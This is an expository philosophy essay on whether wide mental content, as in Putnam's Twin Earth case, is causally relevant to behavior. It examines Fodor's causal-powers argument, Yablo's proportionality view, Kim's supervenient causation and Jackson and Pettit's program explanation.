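# Program explanation and proportionality as defenses of the causal relevance of wide content

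## Wide content and two arguments that it does no causal work

People ordinarily explain what someone does by citing the person's beliefs and desires. For example, a man reaches across a table because he wants water and believes that the glass in front of him holds some. Philosophers call the way a belief or desire represents the world its content, and the everyday explanation treats content as part of the reason the man's arm moved. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have held that this content depends on the thinker's surroundings or history as well as on what goes on inside the thinker. Such content is called wide, or sometimes broad. How it bears on behavior is puzzling, because nerves and muscles move an arm, and the world outside the body can affect the movement only through them.

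To defend the view that wide content matters to behavior, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit appeal to what they call program explanation, and Stephen Yablo appeals to a requirement that causes be proportional to their effects. Both defenses reply to arguments that wide content does no causal work, and those arguments start from a single thought experiment.

### The water case

Hilary Putnam devised the Twin Earth thought experiment for his essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, a man named Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water. A far-off planet, Twin Earth, is exactly like Earth except that in place of H2O it has XYZ, a liquid with a different composition that nobody in 1750 could have told apart from H2O. An exact duplicate of Oscar lives there. Oscar's word "water" refers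 to H2O, but his twin's refers to XYZ, because the twin has never encountered H2O.

Putnam's conclusion concerned words. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon carried it over to thought: Oscar has beliefs and desires about water, while his twin's beliefs and desires are about the other liquid, which philosophers call "twater". (Human bodies consist largely of water, so strictly the two men could not be duplicates. Putnam had other examples without this flaw, such as a planet on which aluminum and molybdenum trade places, and the literature ignores the difficulty.)

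Now suppose each man has a full glass in front of him. Oscar wants water, his twin wants twater, and both reach out. Their arms trace the same path and everything inside the two men is the same, yet they want different things.

Burge gave an example that does not depend on chemistry, in which a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, not knowing that arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints. If everything internal to the patient were the same but doctors in his community used "arthritis" for rheumatic ailments in general, he would have no belief about arthritis at all, because what he thinks depends partly on what other people mean by the word. Burge gave similar examples with sofas and contracts, so if he is right, most ordinary thought has wide content. Wide content also depends on a thinker's past, not just his present location. If Oscar were moved to Twin Earth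 overnight, he would wake up still wanting water and would mistake the twater in the taps for it, because his past dealings with H2O helped to fix what his desire is about.

Narrow content, by contrast, is content that a thinker's internal state fixes on its own, so internal duplicates must share it. Oscar and his twin might share something like a desire for the clear, tasteless liquid that fills the lakes around here. Philosophers dispute whether such content exists, since words like "liquid" and "lake" may themselves have wide contents. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, show that one can at least talk about it systematically by taking everyone who believes that water is wet, adding all their possible duplicates, and saying that the members of this larger class share a bracketed belief that [water is wet].

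Some philosophers avoid the puzzle by rejecting its premise that content is wide. Gabriel Segal points out that people reason and act on concepts such as *witch* and *phlogiston*, which correspond to nothing in their surroundings, and he suspects that the contents that explain action are always narrow. Jackson and Pettit's defense and Yablo's are for those who think Putnam and Burge were right about content and still want to explain actions by it.

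### A threat from below and a threat from within

A property is a way a thing can be, such as being round or desiring water. Mental properties supervene on neural ones if two thinkers cannot differ mentally without differing neurally. A mental property is multiply realizable if different neural properties can constitute its presence on different occasions. For example, two people may be in the same kind of pain though different patterns of neural firing underlie it. The neural property that constitutes the mental property's presence on a given occasion is its realizer.

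Stephen Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, separates two reasons for thinking that Oscar's desire had no part in moving his arm. He introduces one of them with Douglas Spaulding, a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who stands in a cupola giving orders to the town. When the courthouse clock booms, Douglas wrongly believes that he made it boom; the cogwheel and the clapper had already guaranteed the sound. This verdict rests on the exclusion principle, on which X is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X guarantee that outcome. But Douglas also points a finger, and physical events in his brain and nerves likewise guaranteed that movement. If his decision is distinct from those events, then by the same principle he is as deluded about his finger as he is about the clock. Yablo calls this the threat from below. Jaegwon Kim developed this line of thought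 into his causal exclusion argument.

The threat from within starts with Oscar's twin, who does not desire water but whose arm goes out anyway, as would the arm of anyone internally the same in the same circumstances. So a shared internal state seems to be enough for the movement, whether it is a narrow desire, a neural state or something else that does not depend on anything outside the body. The fact that Oscar's desire is about water seems causally idle. Yablo quotes Fred Dretske's observation that one can change or remove such external facts about a person without changing the person's causal powers, and Kim's question of how facts remote from someone in space and time could help explain what that person is doing now.

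In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo makes keeping these two threats apart the first habit, with good reason. The threat from below applies to every mental property that is not identical with a neural one. A headache may have nothing wide about it, but one can still ask whether it made someone wince or whether the firing of neurons caused the wince without it. The threat from within applies only to states whose content depends on the thinker's environment, so it does not affect the headache.

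The rivals are also related to the desire in different ways. In the threat from below, the rival is a neural state that underlies the desire, and a defender can try to show that the two are too closely related to compete as causes. That reply does not work against the internal state that Oscar shares with his twin. Being in that state is not a way of desiring water, because the twin is in it and does not desire water. Even a philosopher who identified each particular desire with a particular brain event would still face the threat from within. They would have to show that the event moved the arm because it was about water, and not because of features it shares with the twin's brain event.

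A further complication, the one that troubles Yablo most, is that an answer to one threat can strengthen the other. A natural answer to the threat from below is that the exact neural state contained more detail than the effect needed. If Oscar's desire for water had involved slightly different neurons, his arm would still have gone out, so the desire seems a better candidate for the cause than the fine neural detail. But the desire appears to fail the same test. If Oscar had wanted twater, with his insides unchanged, his arm would have gone out too. The extra detail is now outside Oscar rather than below the level of psychology, but it seems just as unnecessary for the effect. Any defense of wide content therefore has to be checked against both threats.

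### Fodor's argument from causal powers

Jerry Fodor argued that a scientific psychology could keep beliefs and desires if it classified them by narrow content, but that it would have to give up wide content. He wanted to preserve commonsense psychology, and wrote in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that its collapse would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of the species.

Fodor invented a silly physical distinction to show what is wrong with classifying things by their surroundings. Egan (1991) examines it at length in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* Every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle when a certain dime of Fodor's is heads up, and as a T-particle when it is tails up. Fodor can therefore convert every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime. Physicists would have no use for this distinction, because it has no bearing on what any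 particle can do. Fodor thinks it is the same sort of mistake to classify Oscar's desire and his twin's as different kinds. Applied to Oscar, the argument has the following steps.

1. Psychology classifies mental states by their causal powers, so a property of a mental state has a place in psychological explanation only if it affects the state's causal powers.
2. The causal powers of mental states supervene on the thinker's neural structure.
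3. Oscar and his twin have the same neural structure.
4. So Oscar's desire and his twin's desire have the same causal powers (from 2 and 3).
5. The two desires differ in wide content.
6. So a difference in wide content does not by itself make a difference to causal powers (from 4 and 5).
7. So wide content has no place in psychological explanation (from 1 and 6).

If psychology must nonetheless classify states by content of some kind, narrow content is what remains, and this was the conclusion that Fodor wanted.

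Two things have the same causal powers, in the sense used here, if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow. We therefore have to compare them across contexts rather than each in its own. Suppose one person can lift a chair and another cannot, but only because the second chair is nailed to the floor. Their biceps may still be equally strong. Similarly, when Oscar calls "Bring water!" he gets H2O and his twin gets XYZ, but Oscar would get XYZ if he called out on Twin Earth, so the different results are due to their surroundings rather than to any difference in their causal powers.

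Most early criticism targeted premise 2. Fodor admitted that relations to other things can affect causal powers. Being a planet is a relational property, and it makes a lump of rock travel in an ellipse, which an identical lump alone in space would not do. Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, argues that by admitting this Fodor gave up the general claim that causal powers depend only on a thing's inner structure. Burge similarly objected that biologists identify a thing's powers relative to its normal environment, and that they would distinguish a heart from an organ for pumping waste even if a surgeon could successfully swap the two. By 1991 Fodor had retreated to a narrower position, on which some relational properties affect causal powers but wide content fails a test for being one of them. To pass the test, it must not be a conceptual truth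 that the difference in cause brings the difference in effect. Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, replies that no principled version of his tests can exclude wide content without also excluding the property of being a planet. By the mid-1990s Fodor had given up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

These criticisms weaken premise 2, but they do not clearly show that Oscar's desire for water is causally relevant. Crawford grants that the particular relational properties in Putnam's and Burge's examples do not affect causal powers. If he is right, step 6 is true even if premise 2 is false, and together with premise 1 it still yields the conclusion. Program explanation and proportionality are both challenges to premise 1. On both accounts, Oscar and his twin would move alike in the same circumstances, but a property can help explain what one of them does without making a difference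 to how duplicates move.

### The reply that the twins act differently

A quicker response to the whole problem is to deny that the two men do the same thing. Oscar reaches for water, while his twin reaches for twater. Both say "Water boils at 100°C", but Oscar has stated a fact about H2O, while his twin has said something about XYZ that may well be false. If their actions differ, their different desires have different effects, and wide content does causal work after all. Fodor came to concede that comparing the men across contexts does not remove this difference, because Oscar's request is a request for water wherever he makes it.

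In *Psychosemantics* Fodor answered that the reply proves too much, because the twins' brain states also lead to these utterances. If the utterances count as different behavior, the brain states have different effects and hence different powers. Fodor thought it would be grotesque to say that two molecule-for-molecule identical brains are in different states because of what is in the local rivers. Jones and colleagues objected that even if Oscar's brain state caused him to utter the sentence, and in uttering it he said something true, it does not follow that his brain state caused him to say something true.

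Egan illustrates the flaw with two answering machines. A company sells one to a single person, and it greets callers with "I love you. Please leave a message." It sells a physically identical machine to the Isle of View Hotel, where the same sounds mean "Isle of View. Please leave a message." Linguists would rightly count two different messages, but nobody would infer that the circuits differ, because the difference comes from where the machines are. So Fodor was wrong to think that different behavior would require the twins to have different brain states. But by the same reasoning, his opponents cannot infer a difference in causally relevant mental states from a difference in behavior. They would need an independent argument that the different desires explain the different actions better than the different surroundings do, and Egan finds no such argument.

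Yablo accepts that Oscar does something his twin does not do, but does not rest his case on it. Both men also reach out. An arm rises and a hand closes round a glass, and a full description of the movement need not mention either liquid. People explain that movement too by saying that Oscar wanted water. If wide content were relevant only to actions under descriptions that name the liquid, the skeptic could accept all those descriptions and still conclude that the desire for water had nothing to do with the movement of the arm. Yablo wants to show that the threat from within fails even for the behavior that the twins have in common. This task is harder, and it is the one that matters for whether what a person wants makes a difference to where that person's body goes.

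The fact that the twins behave alike does not show that a narrow or neural state must explain their behavior. Crawford observes that if the two men's glasses were switched without their noticing, each would still drink, and so would two thirsty strangers whose brains were not at all alike. Thirsty people drink what looks like water to them and what they believe is called "water". This generalization covers both Oscar and his twin without mentioning neural structure or narrow content.

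### Producing an effect and being relevant to it

In stating the threat from within, Kim reasons that if the "syntactic" properties of inner states (their form, as opposed to their meaning) do all the causal work, then their semantic properties are idle. He also asks how relational properties could be efficacious in producing behavior. But a property that is not efficacious may not be idle. A property is causally efficacious if it produces the effect, so that the effect occurs in virtue of it. Causal relevance is the broader relation of mattering to the effect, and a property might matter to an effect without producing it.

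Someone who distinguishes causal efficacy from causal relevance can agree that neural properties alone made Oscar's muscles contract, and still ask whether it mattered to his reaching that what he wanted was water. Jackson and Pettit attribute efficacy to the lower-level properties and relevance to content. Yablo goes further and argues that a wide state can itself cause an action, and that it sometimes fits the action better than any cause inside the head.

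## How program explanation works

Jackson and Pettit first used the distinction between efficacy and relevance in 1988, to explain how wide content could matter to behavior. In "Program Explanation: A General Perspective" (1990), they defended it on broader grounds with nonmental examples, such as a square peg that will not go through a round hole. If the distinction holds in such cases, philosophers who apply it to desires are not inventing a special kind of relevance for them.

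### Why a peg's squareness does not stop it

The argument begins with two assumptions that few people would dispute. Anyone who explains an event causally has to cite a property that is causally relevant to it. And one way for a property to be relevant is to be efficacious. The third assumption is more controversial, because it sets out when a property is not efficacious. Let F be the property that someone cites to explain an effect, and let G be some other property. Jackson and Pettit hold that F is not efficacious if three things are true together:

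1. F is efficacious only if G is.
2. F does not help to produce G in the way that G helps to produce the effect.
3. F does not combine with G to help produce the effect.

The last two clauses exempt properties that help produce an effect but depend on something else to do so. A burning match sets off a firework only if the burning fuse does, but the match lit the fuse, so it is an earlier link in the same chain. A spark ignites a room only if there is gas in the air, but the spark and the gas act together. If F could have produced the effect only if G did, and F is neither an earlier link in the chain nor acts together with G, Jackson and Pettit conclude that G produced the effect and F did not.

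They took the peg example from Putnam. In the version in Demeter's *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* (2002), the peg is a rigid cube one inch on each side, and a rigid surface has two holes, a square one an inch high and a round one an inch in diameter. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. Its face measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner, so the corners hit the rim of the round hole. At the points of contact, particles in the peg and particles in the surface repel each other. The peg's squareness can keep it out only if these particles do. But the squareness neither causes the particles to repel each other nor adds a push of its own, so by the three-part condition it is not efficacious.

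Jackson and Pettit apply the same argument to a glass container that cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule, or a small group of them, broke the glass by striking a bond in the surface with enough momentum. The temperature of the water depends on the average energy of all its molecules, and it would have been the same if that molecule had moved more slowly and others faster. So the temperature did not produce the momentum in the way that the momentum produced the crack. The temperature also did not combine with the momentum to cause the crack, since a molecule with that momentum would have broken the bond whatever the temperature of the rest of the water.

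So far this is only a claim about efficacy. Jackson and Pettit reject a fourth assumption, that a property is causally relevant only if it is efficacious. Combined with the first three, it would mean that nobody can explain why the glass cracked by saying that the water was boiling, or why the peg got stuck by saying that it was square. Many explanations in chemistry, biology and economics would fail too, because they cite properties of this kind.

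A critic could instead reject the third assumption. A traffic light's being scarlet is not an earlier cause of its being red, nor does it combine with the redness to stop the cars, yet it would be odd to infer that the redness did nothing to stop them. Perhaps a property and its realizer are too closely related for the efficacy of one to exclude the efficacy of the other. This is roughly Yablo's view. Jackson and Pettit's argument does not rule it out, so the argument shows at most that if higher-level properties are not efficacious, they can still be relevant.

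### Programming for an effect

Jackson and Pettit use an analogy with computers to explain how an inefficacious property can be causally relevant. A sorting program ensures that a list of names will be put in alphabetical order, though only the electrical activity in the circuits rearranges it. Similarly, a peg's being square ensures that some particles or other will block it when someone pushes it at a round hole. Jackson and Pettit say that the squareness *programs* for the peg's getting stuck. An explanation that cites the squareness is a program explanation, and one that cites the particles that blocked the peg is a process explanation.

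By Pettit's definition in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), a higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realizer at a lower level gives rise to a realizer of the effect, and any other possible realizer at that level would have done so too. To apply this to the peg, we hold the surroundings fixed, with the hole an inch across and the surface rigid, and vary the peg. It could be oak or steel, or someone could turn it a few degrees so that different particles meet the rim. As long as it is a rigid one-inch cube, it will not go through.

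The definition mentions a realizer of the effect because effects also come in more and less detailed versions. An oak peg and a steel peg both get stuck, but they leave different scratches on the rim. Squareness programs for the peg's getting stuck but not for the exact pattern of scratches. So whether a property is relevant depends on which aspect of what happened we have in mind.

When a property programs for an effect, its presence necessitates the effect in the circumstances, but its absence need not prevent the effect. For example, a round peg two inches across would also have got stuck. Pettit reserves the term "difference-making" for a stronger relation, in which the absence of the property also programs for the absence of the effect. The two relations work differently in replies to the exclusion argument.

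### How to tell relevant properties from idle ones

Two properties can have the same realizer even though only one of them is causally relevant to a given effect. Suppose a man lets his aluminum ladder touch a power line, and the current kills him. The ladder conducts electricity because electrons move freely through the metal, and these free electrons also make it opaque. So, at least roughly, the same microscopic feature realizes both the ladder's conductivity and its opacity, and that feature helped cause his death. But he died because the ladder was a good conductor, not because it was opaque.

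Jackson and Pettit distinguish the ladder's conductivity from its opacity by a test they call invariance of effect under variation of realization. We keep the property, change what realizes it, and see whether the effect would still have occurred. The man would still have died if the ladder had been a good conductor for some other reason, such as being made of carbon fiber, but he would have lived if it had been opaque because it was made of dry wood.

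The reasoning is familiar from cases that do not involve different levels. Suppose a man swallows the smaller of two doses of arsenic, each more than enough to kill, and dies. The larger dose would have killed him too, so the exact amount did not matter, only that it was lethal. The invariance test treats the possible realizers of a property like the two doses. If they would all have led to the same result, then what they have in common was relevant to it.

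A higher-level property is relevant to an effect only if it guarantees the effect however it is realized. Supervening on an efficacious property is not enough. Suppose a woman who weighs 60 kilograms steps on a weighing machine, and her weight moves the pointer to 60. Anyone who weighs 60 kilograms also weighs less than 100, so her weighing less than 100 supervenes on the property that moved the pointer. But it does not explain why the pointer stopped at 60, because a child of 30 kilograms also weighs less than 100, and under the child the pointer would have stopped at 30. Weighing less than 100 kilograms programs only for the pointer's staying below the 100 mark.

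### What a program explanation adds

Suppose a physicist traced the path of every molecule in the boiling water until one of them cracked the glass. She would know exactly how the crack came about, but she could still fail to notice that if this molecule had missed, another would very soon have hit the glass hard enough to crack it. Saying that the glass cracked because the water was boiling conveys this. As Demeter puts Jackson and Pettit's point, a program explanation gives modal information, which is information about what else could have happened. It covers a range of possible situations that could each have produced the result, including the one that did.

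A program explanation can therefore be worth having even when a complete process explanation is available. The physicist could work out from the laws of motion what would have happened if the molecules had moved differently. But to find out what the cases in which the glass cracks have in common, she would have to group together the arrangements of molecules in which the water is equally hot, and she would then have rediscovered the relevance of temperature. Knowing that temperature is relevant also helps one keep the next glass from cracking, by turning down the heat, whereas identifying the molecule that broke the last glass would not help.

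Explanations that cite fragility are less informative than most program explanations. When someone says that a glass broke on being struck because it was fragile, its fragility does program for its breaking, since any microscopic structure that made the glass fragile would have led it to break. But this is true by definition, because to be fragile is to have some structure that leads a thing to break easily when struck. So we learn almost nothing about the glass from the claim that it would still have broken if a different structure had made it fragile. We do learn that it broke because of how it was made, and not because someone hit it with a sledgehammer. By contrast, no one defines boiling as the state that cracks glass or squareness as the shape that gets stuck in round holes, so it is a discovery that these properties program for those effects. How informative a program explanation is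 thus depends on how much of the effect is already in the definition of the property. This matters for psychology, where many philosophers define mental states partly by the behavior they lead to.

### Kim's model of supervenient causation

In the 1980s Jaegwon Kim had proposed his own account of how higher-level properties take part in causation. On his model of supervenient causation, as Demeter states it, one thing's having F is a supervenient cause of another's having F* if and only if the first thing has a property G that fixes F, the second has a property G* that fixes F*, and there is an objective causal connection between G and G*. For example, a neural state fixes that someone is in pain, a contraction of muscles fixes that she winces, and the neural state causes the contraction. So her pain is a supervenient cause of her wince. The pain contributes nothing over and above what the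 neural state does, and Kim himself described the relation as a kind of epiphenomenal causation. (An epiphenomenon is a by-product that has no effects of its own.)

In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Kim wrote that program explanation "does not substantially differ" from this model. If he is right, content on Jackson and Pettit's account has only informational relevance, meaning that mentioning it points us toward a causal process in which it plays no part. Jackson accepted the comparison and thought it too obvious to need an argument. Demeter argues that both were mistaken.

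An example shows how program explanation differs from Kim's model. During a slow movement at a concert, Fred coughs and the conductor is annoyed. We can explain the annoyance by saying that someone in the audience coughed. That person was Fred, and his cough alone caused the annoyance. The explanation is still a good one, because a cough from any other seat would have annoyed the conductor just as much. This invariance makes it a program explanation. Kim requires only that the lower-level fact fix the higher-level one and cause the effect. But Fred's coughing also fixes the fact that someone in the audience moved, so by Kim's definition that fact is as much a supervenient cause of the annoyance as the fact that someone coughed. It does not program for the annoyance, since most of the ways people move during a concert annoy nobody. The opacity of the ladder also meets Kim's definition but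 fails the invariance test.

The two models therefore lead to different conclusions about the same cases. Kim could add an invariance requirement to his definition, but that would move his view toward Jackson and Pettit's, and the similarity would no longer support his claim that they had only restated his view.

Demeter relies on deeper differences between the models. One is whether physical reality must have a bottom level. Kim needs one, although he sometimes wrote that he did not. If every property supervenes on some lower one, then every causal relation on his model is merely supervenient, and there is no genuine causation for these relations to rest on. Jackson and Pettit can do without a bottom level because, for practical purposes, they let efficacy be relative. Mental properties count as efficacious compared with social ones, neural properties compared with mental ones, and biochemical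 properties compared with neural ones.

Program explanation and Kim's supervenient causation also differ over what mental properties supervene on. Kim's supervenience is mereological, meaning that the properties of a whole depend on the properties and arrangement of its parts. A person's psychology then depends only on what is inside the person, which leaves no room for wide content. Jackson and Pettit designed program explanation to handle wide content, so they need a global form of supervenience, on which mental properties depend on physical facts about the thinker and the surroundings together. Demeter's claim that the two models are incompatible seems too strong. One could keep the form of Kim's definition but let the fixing properties include facts about the environment. Supervenient causation would then cover wide content, but it would still have the flaw that the concert example shows.

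Even if the models differ, Kim can raise a simpler doubt about whether program explanations are causal. He holds that a causal explanation is true only if what it cites is objectively causally related to what it explains, and he wrote that any weaker conception "would merely cheapen the idea of causal explanation." But Jackson and Pettit themselves say that program explanations cite properties that do not produce anything.

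Demeter answers that a cause need only raise the chance of its effect, not bring it about. C is a cause of E if the chance of E is greater with C than without it (ch<sub>C</sub>(E) > ch<sub>∼C</sub>(E)). A wide mental state and a neural state will usually give an action different chances, because the wide state depends on facts about the surroundings as well as on the brain. Demeter concludes that they are two different causes and that neither deprives the other of causal power.

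This proposal does not fit the model it is meant to support. If a rigid one-inch cubic peg and a rigid round hole are given, the peg is certain to get stuck whether we describe it by its shape or by its particles, so a difference in chance cannot distinguish relevance from efficacy. The proposal also requires that the effect be less likely without the cause, which programming in Pettit's sense does not require. The most awkward problem is that Demeter assumes a relevant property has to affect the causal powers of the thing that has it. That is very close to the premise of Fodor's argument that program explanation was supposed to let us reject. A defender of wide content who grants it will again have to show that the difference in content between Twin Earth duplicates affects their causal powers.

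Jackson and Pettit can give Kim a better reply. A falling barometer gives us information about a coming storm because both depend on air pressure, and we could tamper with the barometer without affecting the weather. By contrast, the molecules that break the glass are among those whose motion makes the water hot, and water this hot would have cracked the glass one way or another. Kim may still prefer to keep the word "causal" for production alone. But he would then have to call this relation merely informational, even though it holds independently of what anyone knows and people rely on it when they turn down a stove.

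### Whether invariance is the right test

Invariance may not be necessary for relevance. Pettit's definition requires that *any* possible realizer would have brought about the effect. But a ladder might conduct electricity only because of a metal film so thin that a strong current would vaporize it before harming anyone. The film makes the ladder a good conductor, yet the man would have survived if he had held it. Under Pettit's definition, the possibility of such a ladder makes conductivity irrelevant to the death of the man who held the aluminum one, which cannot be right. Similarly, smoking was surely relevant to many cases of lung cancer, though plenty of people have smoked as much without becoming ill.

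The natural repair is to consider only realizers that could easily have been present, or to require only that most realizers would have led to the effect. But restricting the range makes it easier for causally irrelevant properties to pass the test. Suppose the man bought his ladder from a shop that sells only metal ones. Then any opaque ladder he could easily have been carrying would also have killed him, so his death is invariant under changes in what realizes the opacity. To give the right answers, the range must include wooden ladders but exclude vaporizing films. A defender might reply that wood is an ordinary way to be opaque, whatever the shop stocks, while the film is a bizarre way to conduct electricity. This is reasonable, but the definition does not say what counts as ordinary.

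The test has another weakness that no choice of range will fix. Suppose the aluminum ladder is painted green. Every realizer of the property of being a good conductor *and* green is a good conductor, so every one of them would have killed the man. The property passes the test, even though the paint had nothing to do with his death. In general, if a property guarantees an effect, adding irrelevant detail to it produces a more specific property that also guarantees the effect. Invariance excludes properties that contain too little for the effect, such as opacity, but not those that contain too much. A supporter of program explanation could respond by adding Pettit's condition for difference-making, since the death does not depend on the green paint: a conductive ladder of another color would also have killed the man. Yablo's proportionality requirement, that a cause contain nothing unnecessary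 for its effect, addresses the same problem. The problem is pressing for wide content because the threat from within is the charge that a desire for *water* contains just this sort of irrelevant detail.

The early video game *Pong* may look like a further counterexample. The computer keeps track of where the ball and the paddle are, calculates the ball's next position, and lights up the screen to match. The images on the screen do not push each other, yet the ball turns around so reliably when its image reaches the paddle's that the meeting of the two images seems to program for the bounce.

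The model can handle the video game case if we distinguish two properties. The first, that a bright dot is touching a bright bar, is a property of the picture. We could also realize it by shining a flashlight on the screen to make a dot beside the bar. The ball in the game would carry on undisturbed, so this property fails the invariance test. The second, that the computer's memory assigns the ball and the paddle adjoining positions, is a property of the computer. Any way of storing those positions that the program can read will lead it to reverse the ball, so this property does program for the bounce. It is also roughly what a player has in mind when she says that the ball turned around because it hit the paddle. The example is useful mainly as a warning that a reliable sequence does not show that the earlier event programs for the later one. Both may be effects of something else, so we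 have to check what would happen if the earlier event came about in an unusual way.

### The missing push

Even if the test can be repaired, many readers feel that the account leaves something out. When a man reaches for a glass because he wants water, we think the desire moves him. If the desire only ensures that some neural state or other will move him, its content doesn't seem to produce the movement.

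Jackson and Pettit reply that content is no worse off than almost everything else, because the three-part condition applies at every level. The neural state that moves the man's arm is efficacious only if certain movements of ions are, and it neither precedes them as a separate cause nor combines with them. So it is not efficacious either, and the same reasoning applies to the ions. If efficacy is absolute, only the properties of fundamental physics are efficacious, and if there is no fundamental level, no properties are. Yet we still explain cracked glasses by heat and deaths by arsenic, so a critic who requires content to be efficacious is asking for something that the rest of science does without.

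The reply works against anyone who thinks that neurons are causally efficacious and desires are not, but it does not show that desires are efficacious. The critic must either accept that desires can be causally relevant without being efficacious or deny that anyone outside physics ever finds out why things happen. The second option would trouble Kim less than most, because he took seriously the idea that the search for real causes leads down to the microscopic level. People who accept the relative reading of efficacy can add that individual desires are efficacious compared with social facts, such as a rise in the demand for bottled water.

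The comparison with temperature also supports the causal relevance of wide content less well than that of mental properties in general. The molecules whose motion makes the water hot include the ones that crack the glass. But Oscar's desire counts as a desire for water partly because of his past dealings with H2O, and those are not in his arm or his brain when he reaches out.

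## Whether wide content programs for behavior

Wide content can explain why Oscar reached for the glass only if a property that depends partly on things outside him can program for what his body does. Jackson and Pettit defended this idea as functionalists. Functionalists hold that a state is a desire or a belief because of its role: what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what it causes. In *Functionalism and Broad Content*, first published in 1988, Jackson and Pettit ask what functionalists should say about contents that depend on how things are outside the thinker, and defend what they call the simplest reply.

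### A role that reaches into the surroundings

Functionalists can make room for wide content by letting a state's functional role extend beyond the body. Schroeder (2004), reviewing *Mind, Morality, and Explanation*, the collection that reprints the essay, calls the role that Jackson and Pettit give to desire "long-armed". A short-armed role would run from nerve stimulation to muscle contraction, so Oscar's state and his twin's would have the same one. A long-armed role includes causes such as lakes and taps and effects such as full glasses. The state in Oscar's head arose from his dealings with H2O and tends to lead him to H2O, while the same physical state in his twin is connected with XYZ. Similarly, of two lengths of pipe from the same factory, one may be a water pipe and the other a gas pipe because of what they are connected to.

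This account requires very little of what is inside the head. Jackson and Pettit think that in everyday psychology we assume little more than that people have inner states that mediate between what they perceive and what they do. A desire for water need not be a single state. If a dozen states in different parts of the brain together played its role, we would predict people's behavior from their desires just as well as we do now.

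But defining desires by their roles brings back the problem with fragility. If desiring water is partly being in a state that leads one to get water, then saying that a man reached because he desired water may be as empty as saying that a pill put him to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep. Schroeder presents program explanation as a way to avoid this worry, since in citing the desire we at least convey that some physical process of the right kind took place.

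The explanation of Oscar's reaching is also less trivial than the explanation of a broken glass by its fragility. No one defines the desire for water as the state that makes people reach across tables. The desire makes Oscar reach only if he also believes the glass on the table holds water. If he had believed the only water was in the kitchen, the same desire would have made him stand up. We also learn from the explanation that he was not, for instance, moving the glass away from the edge of the table.

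### Why the twin is not a counterexample

To test whether the desire programs for the reaching, we hold Oscar's circumstances fixed. A glass is within reach, he believes that it holds water, his arm works, and he has no stronger reason to keep still. Then we vary what makes it true that he desires water. Different neurons might be involved, or he might have learned about water from wells and rain barrels rather than from taps. In each case something inside him would still make him reach, so the desire seems to program for the reaching.

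Pettit's definition needs a small adjustment to give this result. The particles that realize the peg's squareness include the ones that block the peg. But what realizes Oscar's desire for water is his neural state together with his past dealings with H2O, and only the neural state makes his muscles contract. So for wide content we have to ask whether every way of having the property includes an internal state that would produce the effect. This keeps to the spirit of the model, since the property still ensures that something will produce the effect.

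Oscar's desire for water programs for his reaching, even though his twin reaches without desiring water. A property can program for an effect that also occurs without it. A peg's squareness, for example, programs for its getting stuck, although a big enough round peg would get stuck too. Likewise, the twin's desire for twater programs for the twin's reaching.

On the program model, Jackson and Pettit can accept that Oscar and his twin have the same causal powers and still hold that Oscar's desire for water is relevant to his raising his arm. *Content and Causal Powers* (2022) instead traces the apparent conflict between wide content and psychological explanation to classifying contents widely but causal powers narrowly, and recommends classifying both in the same way. A defender of wide content who classifies both widely must say that the twins have different powers, which is hard to believe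 about the power to raise an arm.

This is a good answer to Fodor's argument, but the round peg gets stuck because of its own shape and size, whereas the twin reaches because he is in the same internal state as Oscar. So we may still suspect that only this state is causally relevant, and that its connection with H2O accompanies it without contributing to the behavior.

### When wide content guarantees too little

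Some ways of desiring water may not lead to reaching, because people can think of one thing in two ways without realizing it. *The Twin Earth Chronicles* (Pessin and Goldberg 2016) describes Brian Loar's version of an example by Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in France, where he hears that a city called Londres is pretty. He later moves to London, without realizing that it is the same city, and comes to think that London is pretty. In France he believed that if he ever lived in Londres, he would live in a city where the writer Oscar Wilde had lived. Now he believes that he lives in London, but he does not conclude that he lives in a city where Wilde had lived.

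Loar argued that Pierre has two beliefs, although we would report both by saying that he believes London is pretty. The example is also a problem for program explanation. Suppose Pierre had heard both names while still in France and thought they referred to two different cities. He wants to visit Londres, and a bus marked "London" is about to leave. If a thought's content is just which things it is about, then he wants to visit London and believes that the bus is going there. But he doesn't get on. Similarly, someone who wanted a sample of H2O for an experiment, but did not know that H2O is water, might ignore a glass of water in front of him.

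We could add to the circumstances that the person thinks of the city, or the liquid, in the same way in both the desire and the belief. This condition is reasonable because it nearly always holds, but it concerns how a person's thoughts are connected inside the head, so wide content then guarantees the action only with the help of an internal fact. Alternatively, we could say that Pierre's thoughts about Londres and about London differ in content even though they are about the same city. But then what the thoughts are about does not program for the action on its own.

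### Idle conjuncts and the contraceptive pill

Suppose Oscar lives near a post office. Anyone who desires water *and* lives near a post office desires water, so every way of having this combined property includes an internal state that would make Oscar reach. The combined property therefore passes the invariance test, but nobody would say that he reached partly because of where he lived.

The green ladder example raised this difficulty. If □(F → E), where □ means "necessarily, in these circumstances", then □((F & G) → E) for any G, even one that is irrelevant to E. This matters for wide content because Oscar's desire seems to consist of an internal state and a connection with H2O. His desire could therefore pass the test even if the connection with H2O were irrelevant to his reaching.

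Pettit handles a similar problem by adding a condition on programming, that nothing else independently necessitates the effect. For example, a man takes a contraceptive pill and does not become pregnant. Taking the pill seems to program for this result, because he will not become pregnant whatever the pill is made of. But the pill does not explain the result, because his sex independently necessitates it. Taking the pill therefore does not program for the result under Pettit's condition.

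Whether this condition also excludes the post office depends on what "independently" means. The word cannot cover everything distinct from the property in question, because the particles in the peg necessitate its getting stuck, and Jackson and Pettit hold that those particles are distinct from its squareness.

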